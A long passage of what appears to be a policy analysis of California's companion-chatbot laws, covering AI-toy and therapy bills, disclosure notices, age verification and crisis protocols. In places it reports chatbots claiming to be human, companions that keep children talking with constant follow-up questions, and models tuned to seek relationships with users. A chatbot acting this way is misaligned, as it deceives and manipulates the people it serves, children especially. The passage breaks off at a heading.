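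TechNet's point is stronger as an argument about particular duties than about which chatbots the law should cover. A law could include ChatGPT and still let children spend more time on an essay than on a simulated friendship. Adam's Law mostly leaves that to parents, who can change the time limits if they link an account to their child's. Because the definition is broad, companies with borderline products, such as the maker of the school tutor, may not know whether they are operators until a court decides. Whether such uncertainty makes a law unconstitutionally vague is a separate question.

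### Toys and therapy

SB 867, the toy moratorium, is the second of the two laws amending SB 243 that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, it bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell it, and offering one to a retailer. The law defines toys as physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. An earlier version, in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), set the age at under 18.

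The moratorium covers companies that SB 243 doesn't, since manufacturers and shops can violate it without operating a chatbot. It is also the only provision under which meeting the definition of a companion chatbot bars everyone from selling the product. A doll with a few recorded phrases isn't affected, but a teddy bear that holds open-ended conversations almost certainly is. It is less clear whether the moratorium covers a toy that connects to a chatbot on a parent's phone, because the text doesn't define when a toy "includes" one.

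The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* justifies SB 867's temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots by citing researchers who found that AI toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. An analysis for the California Legislature lists Children Now as the bill's sponsor and the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California as opponents. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) calls the ban "overly broad" and argues that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing AB 1064 a year earlier. But a temporary ban on toys still lets children use chatbots on other devices, which AB 1064 might not have allowed.

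SB 903, also by Padilla, would have banned offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that a chatbot "is a therapist or provides therapy", according to Tobey and colleagues. It would have required licensed professionals to review and approve certain uses of AI, such as making therapeutic decisions. Padilla's office said the bill would also have required a client's consent before a therapist used AI to record or transcribe a session.

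Newsom vetoed SB 903 but signed AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). AB 1979 bars clinics and other health care providers from using AI to independently perform clinical work that requires a licence. It doesn't obviously apply to a company that sells a mental health chatbot directly to the public.

SB 903 adds nothing to the chatbot laws. A therapy chatbot usually meets the definition of a companion chatbot because people confide in it. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop such a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is designed for that purpose and federal law regulates it as a medical device. Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law has an equivalent rule for adults.

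## What must users be told, and do the notices work?

SB 243 requires operators to give two notices to users of any age and two more to users they know are children. Adam's Law replaces the two for children with notices whose timing the operator chooses. Research so far suggests that people who talk to companion chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine, and that knowing this does little to stop them from growing attached.

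### The notices in SB 243

The best-known notice is required only if a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. In that case, LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) requires the operator to issue a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The legal standard of a reasonable person means roughly an ordinary, sensible member of the public, so it doesn't matter whether a particular user was fooled. ChatGPT probably never triggers this duty, because people open it knowing it is an AI. A companion chatbot with a human name, a photograph and stories about its day at work could well trigger it, particularly if it claims to be a person. Megan Garcia alleged that the chatbot her son used presented itself as a person.

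SB 243 doesn't stop a chatbot from contradicting the notice. An adult can read a banner stating that a character is artificial and, directly below it, a message from the character claiming to be human. Adam's Law addresses this only for children, by requiring reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to be human or to have emotions.

Operators must also tell every user that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", on the app, the website or whatever else people use to reach the chatbot. SB 243 doesn't require them to explain which minors or why, and it doesn't repeat the words "clear and conspicuous" for this notice, so one line on a sign-up screen would probably be enough.

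The other two notices apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. It must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

Two phrases in SB 243 weaken the three-hour reminder. The reminder applies "by default", which implies that someone can switch it off, but the law doesn't specify who. It also applies only to "continuing" interactions, a term the law doesn't define. A child who talks to a chatbot for two hours, stops for dinner and talks for two more may not get a reminder.

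### What Adam's Law puts in their place

Adam's Law does not change the two general notices. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must also have a way of telling a child that they are interacting with AI. This notice must be "reinforced periodically during extended interactions" and use language and a format suited to a child. A separate provision requires "usage reminders", along with disclosures that are "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "risks prompts" among the safeguards in the June draft, but the enacted text doesn't mention them.

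Neither provision sets an interval, and the law doesn't define "periodically" or "extended". By default, a child's session ends after an hour, so if "extended" meant longer than that, most children would never see the notice a second time. A cautious operator will therefore repeat it at least once within the hour. Another operator could argue that the repeats are meant only for children whose parents have lengthened their sessions, and the wording doesn't rule that out.

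In other ways the new notices are stronger. They aren't among the default settings that a parent can change, so apparently no one in the family can turn them off. They should also reach more children, because operators will have to establish their users' ages or treat everyone as a child. If a service treats everyone as a child, adults will get the periodic notices too. A child whose account is linked to a parent's must be told that the parent may be notified if the chatbot detects signs of danger.

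Children who use adult-only services may lose some notices. SB 243 required the notices for any user the operator knew to be a minor, even on a service that officially bans minors. Adam's Law requires its notices only from operators that admit children, so a 14-year-old who gets past the age check on an adult-only service may receive only the two general notices.

Operators that admit children must also publish a child safety policy on their websites and keep it accurate. The policy must explain how the chatbot's design prevents covered harms and how the chatbot responds when it detects one. It must also describe how the operator identifies children and what it does when it finds one, along with the operator's data and advertising restrictions, default settings, crisis protocol, and measures against harmful replies.

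Few children will read such a document, but parents, journalists and researchers can compare it with what the chatbot does. This comparison is harder when a company has promised nothing specific. However, the law requires only a "high-level description", so a company can publish several pages without committing to much.

### A possible gap in early 2027

The old notice requirements appear to end six months before the new ones begin. The section of Adam's Law that deletes SB 243's rules for known minors has no operative date of its own, so it should take effect with the rest of the statute on 1 January 2027. The section containing the new notices becomes operative on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong also give the January date for the law as a whole and the July date for most of its new obligations.

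If this reading is right, then in the first half of 2027 an operator that knows a user is a child will have no specific duty to tell her that she is talking to AI or to suggest a break. SB 243's rule against producing sexually explicit images for known minors would lapse for the same six months. Both conclusions are inferences from the wording, which no court has yet considered.

When legislators deleted the old rules in the summer of 2026, they didn't give the deletion the July date they had given the replacement, which looks like a drafting accident. The toy moratorium doesn't fix this, since according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) it amends the section on definitions and adds a temporary section.

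The age provisions of Adam's Law probably don't close the gap. They have no delayed date, so from 1 January an operator that doesn't establish its users' ages must "apply the protections afforded to children" to everyone. Those protections include the new notices, but the section that creates them won't be operative until July, so until then there is probably nothing to apply.

The notice for chatbots that would mislead a reasonable person will still apply throughout. A family might argue that a reasonable child is easier to mislead than a reasonable adult. However, Adam's Law uses the phrase "reasonable child" to define covered harms, and legislators didn't add it to SB 243's test when they amended that section. A court could infer that they meant to leave the test unchanged.

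The gap will probably have little practical effect. Operators have already built the 2026 notices and must have new ones ready by July, so most have little reason to switch off the existing ones for half a year. The legislature could also shorten the gap with an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

### A 50-minute chat and a four-hour one

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose assistant that allows children and never presents itself as human, and the operator knows her age. The table lists the notices she would be entitled to.

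| Rules in force | 50-minute chat | Four-hour chat |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, until 31 December 2026 | Disclosure that she is interacting with AI; suitability notice somewhere on the service; no break reminder | The same, plus one reminder by the three-hour mark to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| The possible gap, 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Suitability notice only | Suitability notice only |
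| Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | AI notice in age-appropriate language, perhaps repeated; usage reminders at times the operator chooses; suitability notice | Blocked by the default time limits. If a parent has raised them: the same notices, with the AI notice repeated at intervals the operator chooses |

If she were talking to a character that could pass for human, SB 243's conditional notice would be due in every row.

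Adam's Law's default settings limit her to two hours a day on any one operator's chatbots, so she can't reach SB 243's three-hour mark with a single operator. The limit doesn't count time on other operators' chatbots, so she could still chat for four hours a day by using two operators. Each would time its reminders based only on her two hours with its own chatbots.

### Customer service chatbots

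AB 1609, which Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, covers many of the customer service bots that SB 243 excludes. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally.

A covered business may not represent that a customer service chatbot is human, a flat prohibition that SB 243 lacks. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a bot that answers the telephone must say it aloud. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

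The exemptions cover most hospital communications and consumer reporting agencies. The definition of "services" also excludes services with a free version that users can pay to upgrade, so a large company that sells only such services may not be covered.

AB 1609 adds to a 2018 California law that prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The older law requires an intent to deceive, but AB 1609 requires large businesses to disclose regardless of intent. Smaller businesses must follow only the 2018 law, unless their bot also qualifies as a companion.

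### Do the notices tell users anything new?

An identity notice can work only on people who don't know they are talking to an AI, or who know but lose sight of it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides fairly direct evidence about the first group. In its experiment, about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Beforehand, 494 saw a label stating that it was an AI, 497 saw a disclosure of its persuasive intent, and 509 saw neither. The label had little room to improve awareness, because 98% of those who saw neither notice still chose "AI chatbot" when asked afterwards whom they had talked with, compared with 99% in each of the other groups.

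The controls hadn't learned this from the chatbot, since a scan found no conversation in which it described itself as an AI unprompted. But participants in an online study may expect to meet a chatbot, and a short policy discussion is very different from months of talking to a chatbot that plays a boyfriend. The finding applies best to general-purpose assistants, for which SB 243 would rarely require the conditional notice anyway.

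Nearly 30% of the study's control group reported seeing an AI label they were never shown, so asking users whether they noticed a disclosure is a poor test of whether they did. The study also found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. It may therefore be more useful to tell people what a chatbot is trying to get them to do than to tell them that it is an AI. California doesn't require this kind of disclosure for companion chatbots, although a notice that a character was built to keep its user talking would be easy to write.

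People who use companion chatbots can also become attached to them while knowing they are AI. Most of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) were deeply engaged with the chatbot emotionally while remaining aware that it was constructed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the psychology of relationships, calls this state "dual consciousness". It quotes a Replika user who knew "in the back of my head" that the companion was an AI and was happy with her all the same. Readers of novels similarly care about characters they know are fictional, so a reminder every three hours that a companion is an AI would probably do little to weaken a user's attachment.

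Most of this evidence comes from adults, and an 11-year-old may respond differently. According to studies cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), younger adolescents are more inclined than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots. So the case for the notices is stronger for children than for adults, and Adam's Law is at least aimed at the right group.

### Notices and the chatbot's manner

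In the experiment closest to this question, Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two conversations in which a chatbot helps a pupil whose group has ignored her ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot is warm, speaks in the first person and promises always to be there. In the "transparent" version, it gives similar advice in a neutral tone and mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings. The conversations were almost the same length and were shown in random order.

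The adolescents rated both chatbots from 1 to 5. The last column below shows the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings varied among the adolescents.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.7 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.7 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.6 |
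| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.4 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.3 |

These differences are moderate to fairly large for conversations of fewer than 200 words. Kim and colleagues say the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but the average ratings differ more on helpfulness than on trust, so adolescents may find the transparent style less helpful. Those who preferred the relational chatbot also had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others, so they seem to have the most reason to keep some distance from a chatbot.

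The transparent chatbot's lower scores could come entirely from its tone, which was cooler in every sentence, rather than from the notice. Participants also read someone else's conversation once, which is different from having their own repeatedly interrupted by reminders. If tone caused most of the difference, a banner above an affectionate chatbot would have little effect.

Other research suggests that the chatbot's manner matters a good deal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment, including how much people relied on the AI and how freely they confided in it. Attachment was highest when the model sought a relationship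 moderately, and it grew even as people found the conversations less enjoyable. Operators control this setting, or a similar one, regardless of what they tell users in their notices.

Whether seeing a chatbot as human-like does harm is less certain. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The study had 183 participants, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

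Within the chatbot group, people who most wanted to connect with others saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more. This fits the theory behind the notices, that users will be less affected by a chatbot if they see it as less human. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to see the chatbot as human. Lonelier or more imaginative people might be more likely to humanise a chatbot and also to notice more effects from it. The researchers also didn't test reminders.

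### Could a reminder do harm?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media respectively, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that mandatory reminders may not work and could even do harm. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they reason that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in anyone tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. It could also hurt people who are already isolated, because it interrupts the one conversation that makes them feel less alone to tell them no one is there.

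The first argument is plausible but goes further than the evidence. People confide in chatbots because chatbots are machines, but they already know this, so a reminder won't necessarily make them confide more. The second is more convincing because it requires only that a reminder arrive at a bad moment. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises the same concern and suggests that it may be better to leave users' ambivalence about a chatbot's mind alone. This is an inference, as the study examined how people perceive chatbots and did not test reminders.

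Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed such a wish. One message can't establish that a reminder would provoke the wish, so the effect is unproven, but the risk is still a reason to word reminders carefully.

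Researchers disagree about when reminders should appear. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that a single disclosure may not prevent attachment and suggests reminders "during emotionally charged exchanges". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to cause distress during those exchanges, and that it may be better to pause them then. Neither side has an experiment that settles the question. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are calling for research on the best wording and on how reminders affect dependence, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works.

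This makes the loose wording of Adam's Law look better. An operator following SB 243 has to interrupt a known minor at the three-hour mark even if she is describing a traumatic experience. Under Adam's Law, the operator can wait twenty minutes or phrase the notice more kindly. But an operator can also use that freedom to make its notices rare and easy to ignore, and a prosecutor would find that harder to prove than a missed three-hour deadline.

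*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes another approach, in which a chatbot must answer truthfully whenever a user asks whether it is an AI or a human. Users who enjoy the fiction of talking to a person could keep it until they want to check. This would suit adults on companion services, and it would fix SB 243's problem with characters that deny being artificial. It would work less well for children, because a child who believes the chatbot is human may never think to ask.

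### Break reminders

There is even less evidence on break reminders. No published trial appears to have tested them in companion chatbots, so no one yet knows how many children stop chatting when they see one.

Some evidence suggests that the reminders must compete with companions that encourage users to keep talking. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended each turn with another question. When one man told his companion that her words had made him feel better, which might have been a natural place to stop, she asked him to describe the feeling. Another participant's companion asked him, as he left for school, to tell her that night how everything had gone. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but a child who receives one reminder in three hours may receive a hundred follow-up questions in that time from characters she likes.

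Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. The companion that asked about school might not break that rule, since it asked its user only once to come back. The law's list also doesn't include ending every reply with a question. The default time limits will probably do more than the rule or the reminders, because they end the session whether or not the child wants to stop.

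## How must a company establish which users are children?

Adam's Law requires operators either to establish each user's age or to treat every user as a child. SB 243 required neither, so an operator could avoid its rules for known minors by never asking users their age.

Section 21811 of Adam's Law removes that option. An operator that chooses to establish ages must first use the age signal from the user's device. If the signal doesn't establish the user's age, the operator must use the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. An operator that doesn't establish ages must give every user the protections for children. Eichen and Leong note that in many other states' chatbot laws, the protections depend on whether the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

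### The age signal

The signal comes from the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the birth date or age of the device's main user. The person answering is supposed to be an adult or the user's parent. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When the user downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app's developer must request the signal, which contains the user's bracket. From then on, the Act treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

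Nobody has to check the age entered when a device is set up, so a 15-year-old setting up her own phone can enter her mother's birth date. If she borrows her mother's laptop, she will appear to be an adult, because the signal describes the device's main user. Developers must override the signal if they have "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different, such as an age that a parent entered for a linked account. A statistical guess based on how someone writes probably doesn't meet that standard. Developers that make a good faith effort to comply with the Act aren't liable for an incorrect signal, but the Act doesn't specify whether this also protects them from claims under Adam's Law.

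The legislature revised the Act in 2026 through AB 1856, which became law on the same day as Adam's Law. The 2025 text defined a "user" as a child, which made it unclear how the Act applied to adults' devices. AB 1856 deleted that definition, according to the CalMatters bill record (2026). The change matters for chatbots because operators need to know which users are adults as well as which are children. AB 1856 also exempts operating systems whose licences let people copy, modify and redistribute them, such as most versions of Linux.

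From 1 January 2027, setup on a new device "requires" an age. For devices set up before then, operating systems have until 1 July 2027 to offer a feature that "allows", but does not require, the owner to enter one. Many owners will presumably ignore this feature, and their phones may never send a signal.

### When there is no signal

The largest gap is in web browsers. Earlier drafts of AB 1856 would have extended the signal to browsers and websites, but legislators removed that part. If a user has a chatbot's app, what the developer knows about her age still applies when she logs in to its website from the same device. If she has only ever used the website, the operator has no signal and must rely on SB 976 instead.

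According to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026), SB 976 lets a social media platform show a user an addictive feed only if the platform actually knows that the user isn't a minor, has "reasonably determined" this, or has a parent's verifiable consent. Adam's Law uses only the "reasonably determined" standard, so a parent's consent can't replace the age check.

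The Attorney General proposed regulations on 15 May 2026 that explain what counts as a reasonable determination. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations* would let platforms analyse a user's face or voice, draw inferences from behaviour and account data, check an identity document, or use a cryptographic proof that shows someone is an adult without revealing anything else. Any method would have to be reasonably effective, and its accuracy would have to be measurable. Platforms would not be allowed to require a government identity document.

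Under the proposed regulations, a self-declared age isn't enough, whether the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Neither is an age limit in the terms of service or a payment method that minors can use. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the Department cites studies showing that self-declaration is inaccurate and that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms exclude them. A platform also can't treat an inconclusive result as proof of adulthood or disregard its own data. A platform whose advertising system has classed a user as a teenager, for example, will struggle to justify treating her as an adult.

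Yet under the same regulations, an age signal counts as actual knowledge, although it also relies on a declared age that nobody checks. The argument for treating the signal differently is that a parent often sets up a child's phone and enters the age once, with no particular app in mind, while a child on a sign-up page has an immediate reason to lie. This argument is reasonable for a 10-year-old's tablet but weak for a 16-year-old who buys her own phone.

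The SB 976 standard doesn't fit chatbots perfectly, because it covers only whether a user is an adult. Some rules in Adam's Law depend on whether a child has turned 16, which the signal shows but a check for adulthood doesn't. The proposed regulations also require platforms to hear appeals from users they have classed as minors and to publish a report on their methods. Those duties were written for social media, and section 21811 clearly borrows only the age determination. An adult whom an operator wrongly classes as a child may therefore have no legal right to appeal, though most operators have a commercial reason to allow appeals.

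The regulations weren't final in late November 2026, when the Department was still reviewing public comments, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Once the Department submits the rules, California's Office of Administrative Law has 30 working days to review them, and Alston & Bird (2026) note that changes to the text could require another 15 days of comments. The Department will probably miss SB 976's deadline of 1 January 2027 for adopting the regulations unless that review is unusually quick. If it does, the statutory standard would still apply, but operators would have only a draft to guide them. New York's Attorney General released final rules for a similar law on 28 July 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2026).

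### January or July 2027?

Section 21811 applies from 1 January 2027 because it lacks the clause that delays most of Adam's Law until 1 July. The laws it relies on also start in January. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) reported on 24 November that AB 1043 and SB 976 were still due to take effect on 1 January.

For the first six months, however, the duty will probably have little effect, because an operator can choose to protect everyone and the protections will not yet be in force. Operators that start checking ages in January will receive no age signal from many older devices. July is therefore the practical deadline for most operators, although one that plans to exclude children would be wise to have its checks working earlier.

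### Treating everyone as a child

An operator that doesn't establish its users' ages must give adults the children's version of its chatbot, with persistent conversational memory and push notifications turned off and use limited to two hours a day. The limit would apply even to adults who rely on the chatbot throughout the workday. The operator can't change these settings for a user until it has "actual knowledge" that the user isn't a child.

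An age signal of 18 or over gives the operator actual knowledge that the user is an adult, but a face scan might not, because SB 976 distinguishes actual knowledge from a reasonable determination, and Adam's Law uses only the stricter term, actual knowledge, here. An adult on a website might have to show an identity document to turn memory back on, even though a face scan would have been enough if the operator had chosen to establish ages. A court could avoid this by accepting a reliable estimate as actual knowledge, but the text doesn't make clear whether an estimate counts.

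Actual knowledge that a user is an adult also lets the operator change only the default settings. The other protections apply to "all users", which on a literal reading includes a 40-year-old whose age the operator has confirmed. The operator would have to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from simulating romance with her or flattering her excessively, and it couldn't use her conversations to target advertising at her. A romance app couldn't realistically work under these rules, but a homework tutor could, since few of its users want romance or sessions lasting several hours.

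Companies that run large general-purpose assistants will more likely establish ages where they can and give everyone else the children's version. The statute presents these two options as alternatives, so it doesn't expressly allow combining them, but a court would have little reason to object to extra protection. ChatGPT already works similarly. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, apply its safeguards for teenagers. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

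### How often are age checks wrong?

An age check can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child, and reducing one error usually increases the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests software that estimates age from faces. One of its tests, Challenge 25, covers systems that pass only people who look at least 25. This margin catches many teenagers who look 19 or 20, but it also flags most adults in their early twenties.

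The best algorithm on this test in one of NIST's updates came from the German company Dermalog. It wrongly passed 1.7% of people who were too young, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Error rates in practice may well be higher, because NIST's images include visa photographs, which are usually clearer than a selfie taken in a dark bedroom, and because children can try to fool a live system with someone else's picture.

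No comparable public test appears to exist for age prediction based on behaviour. OpenAI says its predictions can change over time, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be switched to the one for teenagers. The proposed SB 976 regulations would require platforms to publish figures on how well their methods identify minors. If that requirement covers chatbots, behavioural systems would be much easier to compare.

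The regulations also give an example of the error rates a platform might report. In the example, the platform's age check would wrongly pass 1% of children aged 8 to 13, 2% of those aged 14 or 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. These figures suggest the level of accuracy the Department has in mind, but they are not measurements or legal limits.

Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users, of whom 180,000 are under 25, and 100,000 users who are children. Of the children, 10,000 are aged 8 to 13, 40,000 are 14 or 15, 25,000 are 16 and 25,000 are 17. At the Department's example rates, the check would pass 100 + 800 + 2,000 + 3,750 = 6,650 children as adults. The error rates for adults in the table are assumptions, as is the share of children whose devices have the wrong age.

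| Age check | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children |
|---|---|---|
| Department's example rates, if the check flags 5% of adults | 6,650 | 45,000 |
| Dermalog's face algorithm on Challenge 25, if it flags 80% of adults under 25 and 5% of older adults | 1,700 | 180,000 |
| Age signal, if one child in ten has a device set to 18 or over | 10,000 | Probably few |

Because adults outnumber children nine to one, even a small error rate among adults would misclassify many people as children. With the face algorithm, nearly two-thirds of the users in the children's version would be adults. Misclassified adults could ask for another check, but an adult-only service would block them until they passed it.

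With the Department's example rates, 86% of undetected children are 16 or 17. They are the hardest to tell from adults, and Adam Raine was 16. Operators must treat the age signal as the main evidence of a user's age, even though it could miss more children than either of the other checks, depending on how honestly families answer one question.

### Privacy and anonymity

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes all mandatory age checks. In a July statement on AB 1856, EFF (2026) argued that age verification links people's offline identity to their online activity, and that the collected data can be leaked, stolen or misused. This objection is especially strong for companion chatbots, because people tell them things they wouldn't post under their own names. EFF also considers AB 1043 unconstitutional.

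Supporters reply that an age bracket reveals much less than an identity document. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla calls the signal "privacy protective", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes it as "non-identifying". The signal gives only one of four age brackets, while a driving licence shows a name, a face, an address and an exact date of birth. Developers may not request more data than they need to comply with the Act, or share the signal for unrelated purposes. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* presents the Act as part of a move away from age checks by individual websites, whose security risks became obvious after a data breach at the chat service Discord.

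EFF accepts that AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to verify ages. It predicts that operating systems and app stores will verify them anyway, because they face penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child. The Act makes this less likely than EFF suggests, since it protects them from liability for a wrong age signal if they make a good faith effort to comply. A company that only asks for a user's age and passes on the answer should be fairly safe.

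The signal reveals more than its supporters suggest, because it identifies children to every app that receives it, including apps whose developers shouldn't be trusted with that information. If an app receives an updated signal on the day a user turns 18, it can also work out their exact date of birth.

The supporters' reply is still mostly convincing for apps, but it doesn't help people who use chatbots only in a browser. To establish their ages, an operator needs something more revealing, such as a face scan, an identity document or an analysis of their behaviour. EFF welcomed the decision to drop browsers and websites from AB 1856, and withdrew its opposition to the bill partly for that reason. For chatbot users, though, a signal sent through the browser might have made a face scan unnecessary. EFF would presumably reply that neither should be required.

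The proposed SB 976 regulations meet some of the privacy objections. Platforms could collect only the data they need for the age check, couldn't use it for anything else, and would have to delete it as soon as they no longer needed it for compliance. The Department would not let platforms make identity documents compulsory, because some people don't have them and they can expose a home address or end up in a breach. EFF's objections to them are similar. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, "applauds" the proposed rules as protective of both privacy and speech. But in an April guide, EFF (2026) rejects even cryptographic proofs as a solution.

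Predicting age from behaviour avoids collecting documents from most users, but the operator must continually analyse how people use the chatbot. Adults whom the system mistakes for children may still have to provide identification. OpenAI acknowledged that asking for it is "a privacy compromise for adults" but called it a worthy trade-off, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

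Adults who want to avoid every age check can still use a chatbot whose operator treats all users as children, if they accept a limit of two hours a day and no memory of earlier conversations. Adult-only services can't offer them access without an age check.

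## What must a chatbot do and avoid when the user is a child?

From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must follow a crisis protocol, start every child on restrictive settings that only a parent can loosen, and take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of harmful reply. Adam's Law also limits advertising to children and the use of what they tell a chatbot. An operator can usually comply with the crisis rules without telling a parent that a child is in danger, so the rules are looser than some news reports suggested.

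### Crisis response

Under SB 243, an operator may not let a chatbot talk to users of any age unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. A message with a phone number is probably enough for the referral, and SB 243 doesn't require anyone at the company to read the conversation or contact anyone else.

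Adam's Law requires a further, documented protocol for children. The protocol must include timely support within the service and a clear referral to a crisis line, which adds little to SB 243. The important new duty applies when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, it can notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so. It can also give the child a direct connection to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, or to an equivalent service, such as a button that places the call from the child's phone.

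When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must either alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line, as Eichen and Leong explain. Lecher's report is less accurate because it mentions only the alert to parents. Nearly every operator will need the crisis connection, because many children won't have a linked parent. An operator that has built this connection can use it for every child and never notify a parent at this stage.

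An operator can't choose parental notice if it would "risk a threat of serious harm to the child". A girl who has written that her stepfather hits her would come under this exception, and so might a boy who expects his parents to throw him out if they learn he is gay. When the exception applies, the operator must use the crisis connection. The bar for the exception is low, but the law doesn't require operators to look for such dangers, so whether they recognise one will depend mostly on what the child has mentioned.

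The duty depends on what the operator "determines", and the law sets no standard for how well the operator's systems must detect danger. A company whose software misses most warning signs will rarely have to act on them, although a family could argue that such a company has no real crisis protocol. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is true, Adam's Law would have required OpenAI to do more only if it had also concluded that he was in imminent danger.

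### The wider duty to tell a parent

Section 21812.5 requires notice to a parent in more cases, but usually only after a child has come to harm. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, unless it has already done so. This applies whether or not the accounts are linked, and even if the operator earlier chose the crisis line. But the duty applies only "if practicable", which probably excuses an operator that has no contact details for a parent. The section also requires the operator to preserve the relevant conversations.

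Unlike the rule on imminent threats, section 21812.5 has no exception for cases where notice would endanger the child. This may be an oversight, since a child who fears her father has just as much reason to fear him after she has hurt herself. A court could treat dangerous notice as impracticable, but that word normally describes something that cannot be done rather than something unwise.

The section also requires that the operator know of the death or self-harm "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". If this phrase describes how the operator found out, it fits a child who tells the chatbot that she has hurt herself, but it hardly fits a death, which a company would normally learn about from relatives or the news. If it means that the conversations led to the harm, few operators will admit they knew that.

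Neither duty covers a child who threatens someone else. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the case of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but didn't alert Canadian police. Even if she had been 16 and living in California, Adam's Law wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell her parents or the police.

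### No mandatory pause

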